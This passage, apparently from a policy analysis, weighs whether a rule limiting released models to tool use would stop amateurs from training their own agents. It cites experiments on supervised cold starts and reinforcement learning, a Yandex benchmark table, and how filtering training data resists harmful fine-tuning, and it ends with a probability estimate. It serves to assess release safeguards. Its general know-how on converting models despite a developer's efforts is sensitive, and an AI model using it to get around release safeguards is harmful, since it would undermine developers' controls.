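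Yandex then applied reinforcement learning to versions trained with and without this data, again after the same cold start. Training was more stable for the version trained on tool-use data, and that version reached a higher level. Yandex gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown.

It does give scores for another one. Late in the original training, Yandex added a stage devoted to reasoning and tool use. It gave the same cold start to the versions from before and after this stage, without reinforcement learning:

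| Benchmark | Before the stage (%) | After the stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, tool calls | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Tau2, customer service | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| VitaBench, everyday services | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 31.0 | 54.2 |

The shop owner's task most resembles customer service, where skipping the stage lowered the score by less than 5 points, compared with 23 for software repair. The stage taught both reasoning and tool use, so these scores don't measure how much each contributed. But even if a developer left both out of a released model, a skilled team could still turn it into a useful customer-service agent.

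Several smaller experiments tested whether the cold start is necessary. *ASTER* (2026) trained the same four-billion-weight reasoning model in three ways. One began with 45,000 supervised examples, and the other two went straight to reinforcement learning, one of them with a reward designed to encourage tool use. The version with the examples kept using tools heavily throughout training and scored consistently higher. *ImagineAgent* (2026) also tried going straight to reinforcement learning, using a model that interprets images, but the model called its tools less and less often. The researchers suspect that the tools' output looked too different from the model's original training data, and they added a supervised stage.

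Other experiments succeeded without a cold start. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to train agents to search through software projects. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), GRPO did better without the cold start on ToolWOZ, a test of tool use in conversation. But that experiment started with Qwen3.5-4B, which could already work as an agent, since it could repair real software before the Arctic-SWE team trained it. So supervised examples may have taught it little.

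*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that models that tend to reason at length need supervised examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, whereas models trained to follow instructions are better suited to learning tool use directly by reinforcement learning. A tool-only rule would probably allow both kinds of model.

An amateur, then, mainly needs good examples, which are easier to get than it might seem. The *Demystifying* team prepared a set of 3,000, and the developer of the debugging agent had GPT-5-mini produce 1,593. PostTrainBench is further evidence, since Claude Opus 4.6 taught base models function calling mostly by supervised fine-tuning. But function calling is a small part of what an agent does, and none of these experiments used a model whose developer had tried to make the conversion difficult.

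A developer might try to do so by filtering the original training data. The 2026 safety report cites research in which filtering out harmful examples made models ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training did, though filtering may also remove useful abilities. Tool use would probably be harder to filter out than knowledge of a particular weapon, because a model that can write programs can also write commands, and a useful model has to be able to write programs.

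The extra step adds one more guess to the estimate. If 30% of the 300 groups that can train an own-task agent could also start from a tool-like model, 90 would remain. With the same 1% chance of publication for each group, the chance that at least one publishes a suitable agent falls from 95% to 60%. It would be 14% if only 5% of the groups could manage the extra step, and 91% if 80% could. On these numbers, a tool-only rule could lower the chance substantially if conversion is very hard, but only slightly if conversion takes just a few thousand examples.
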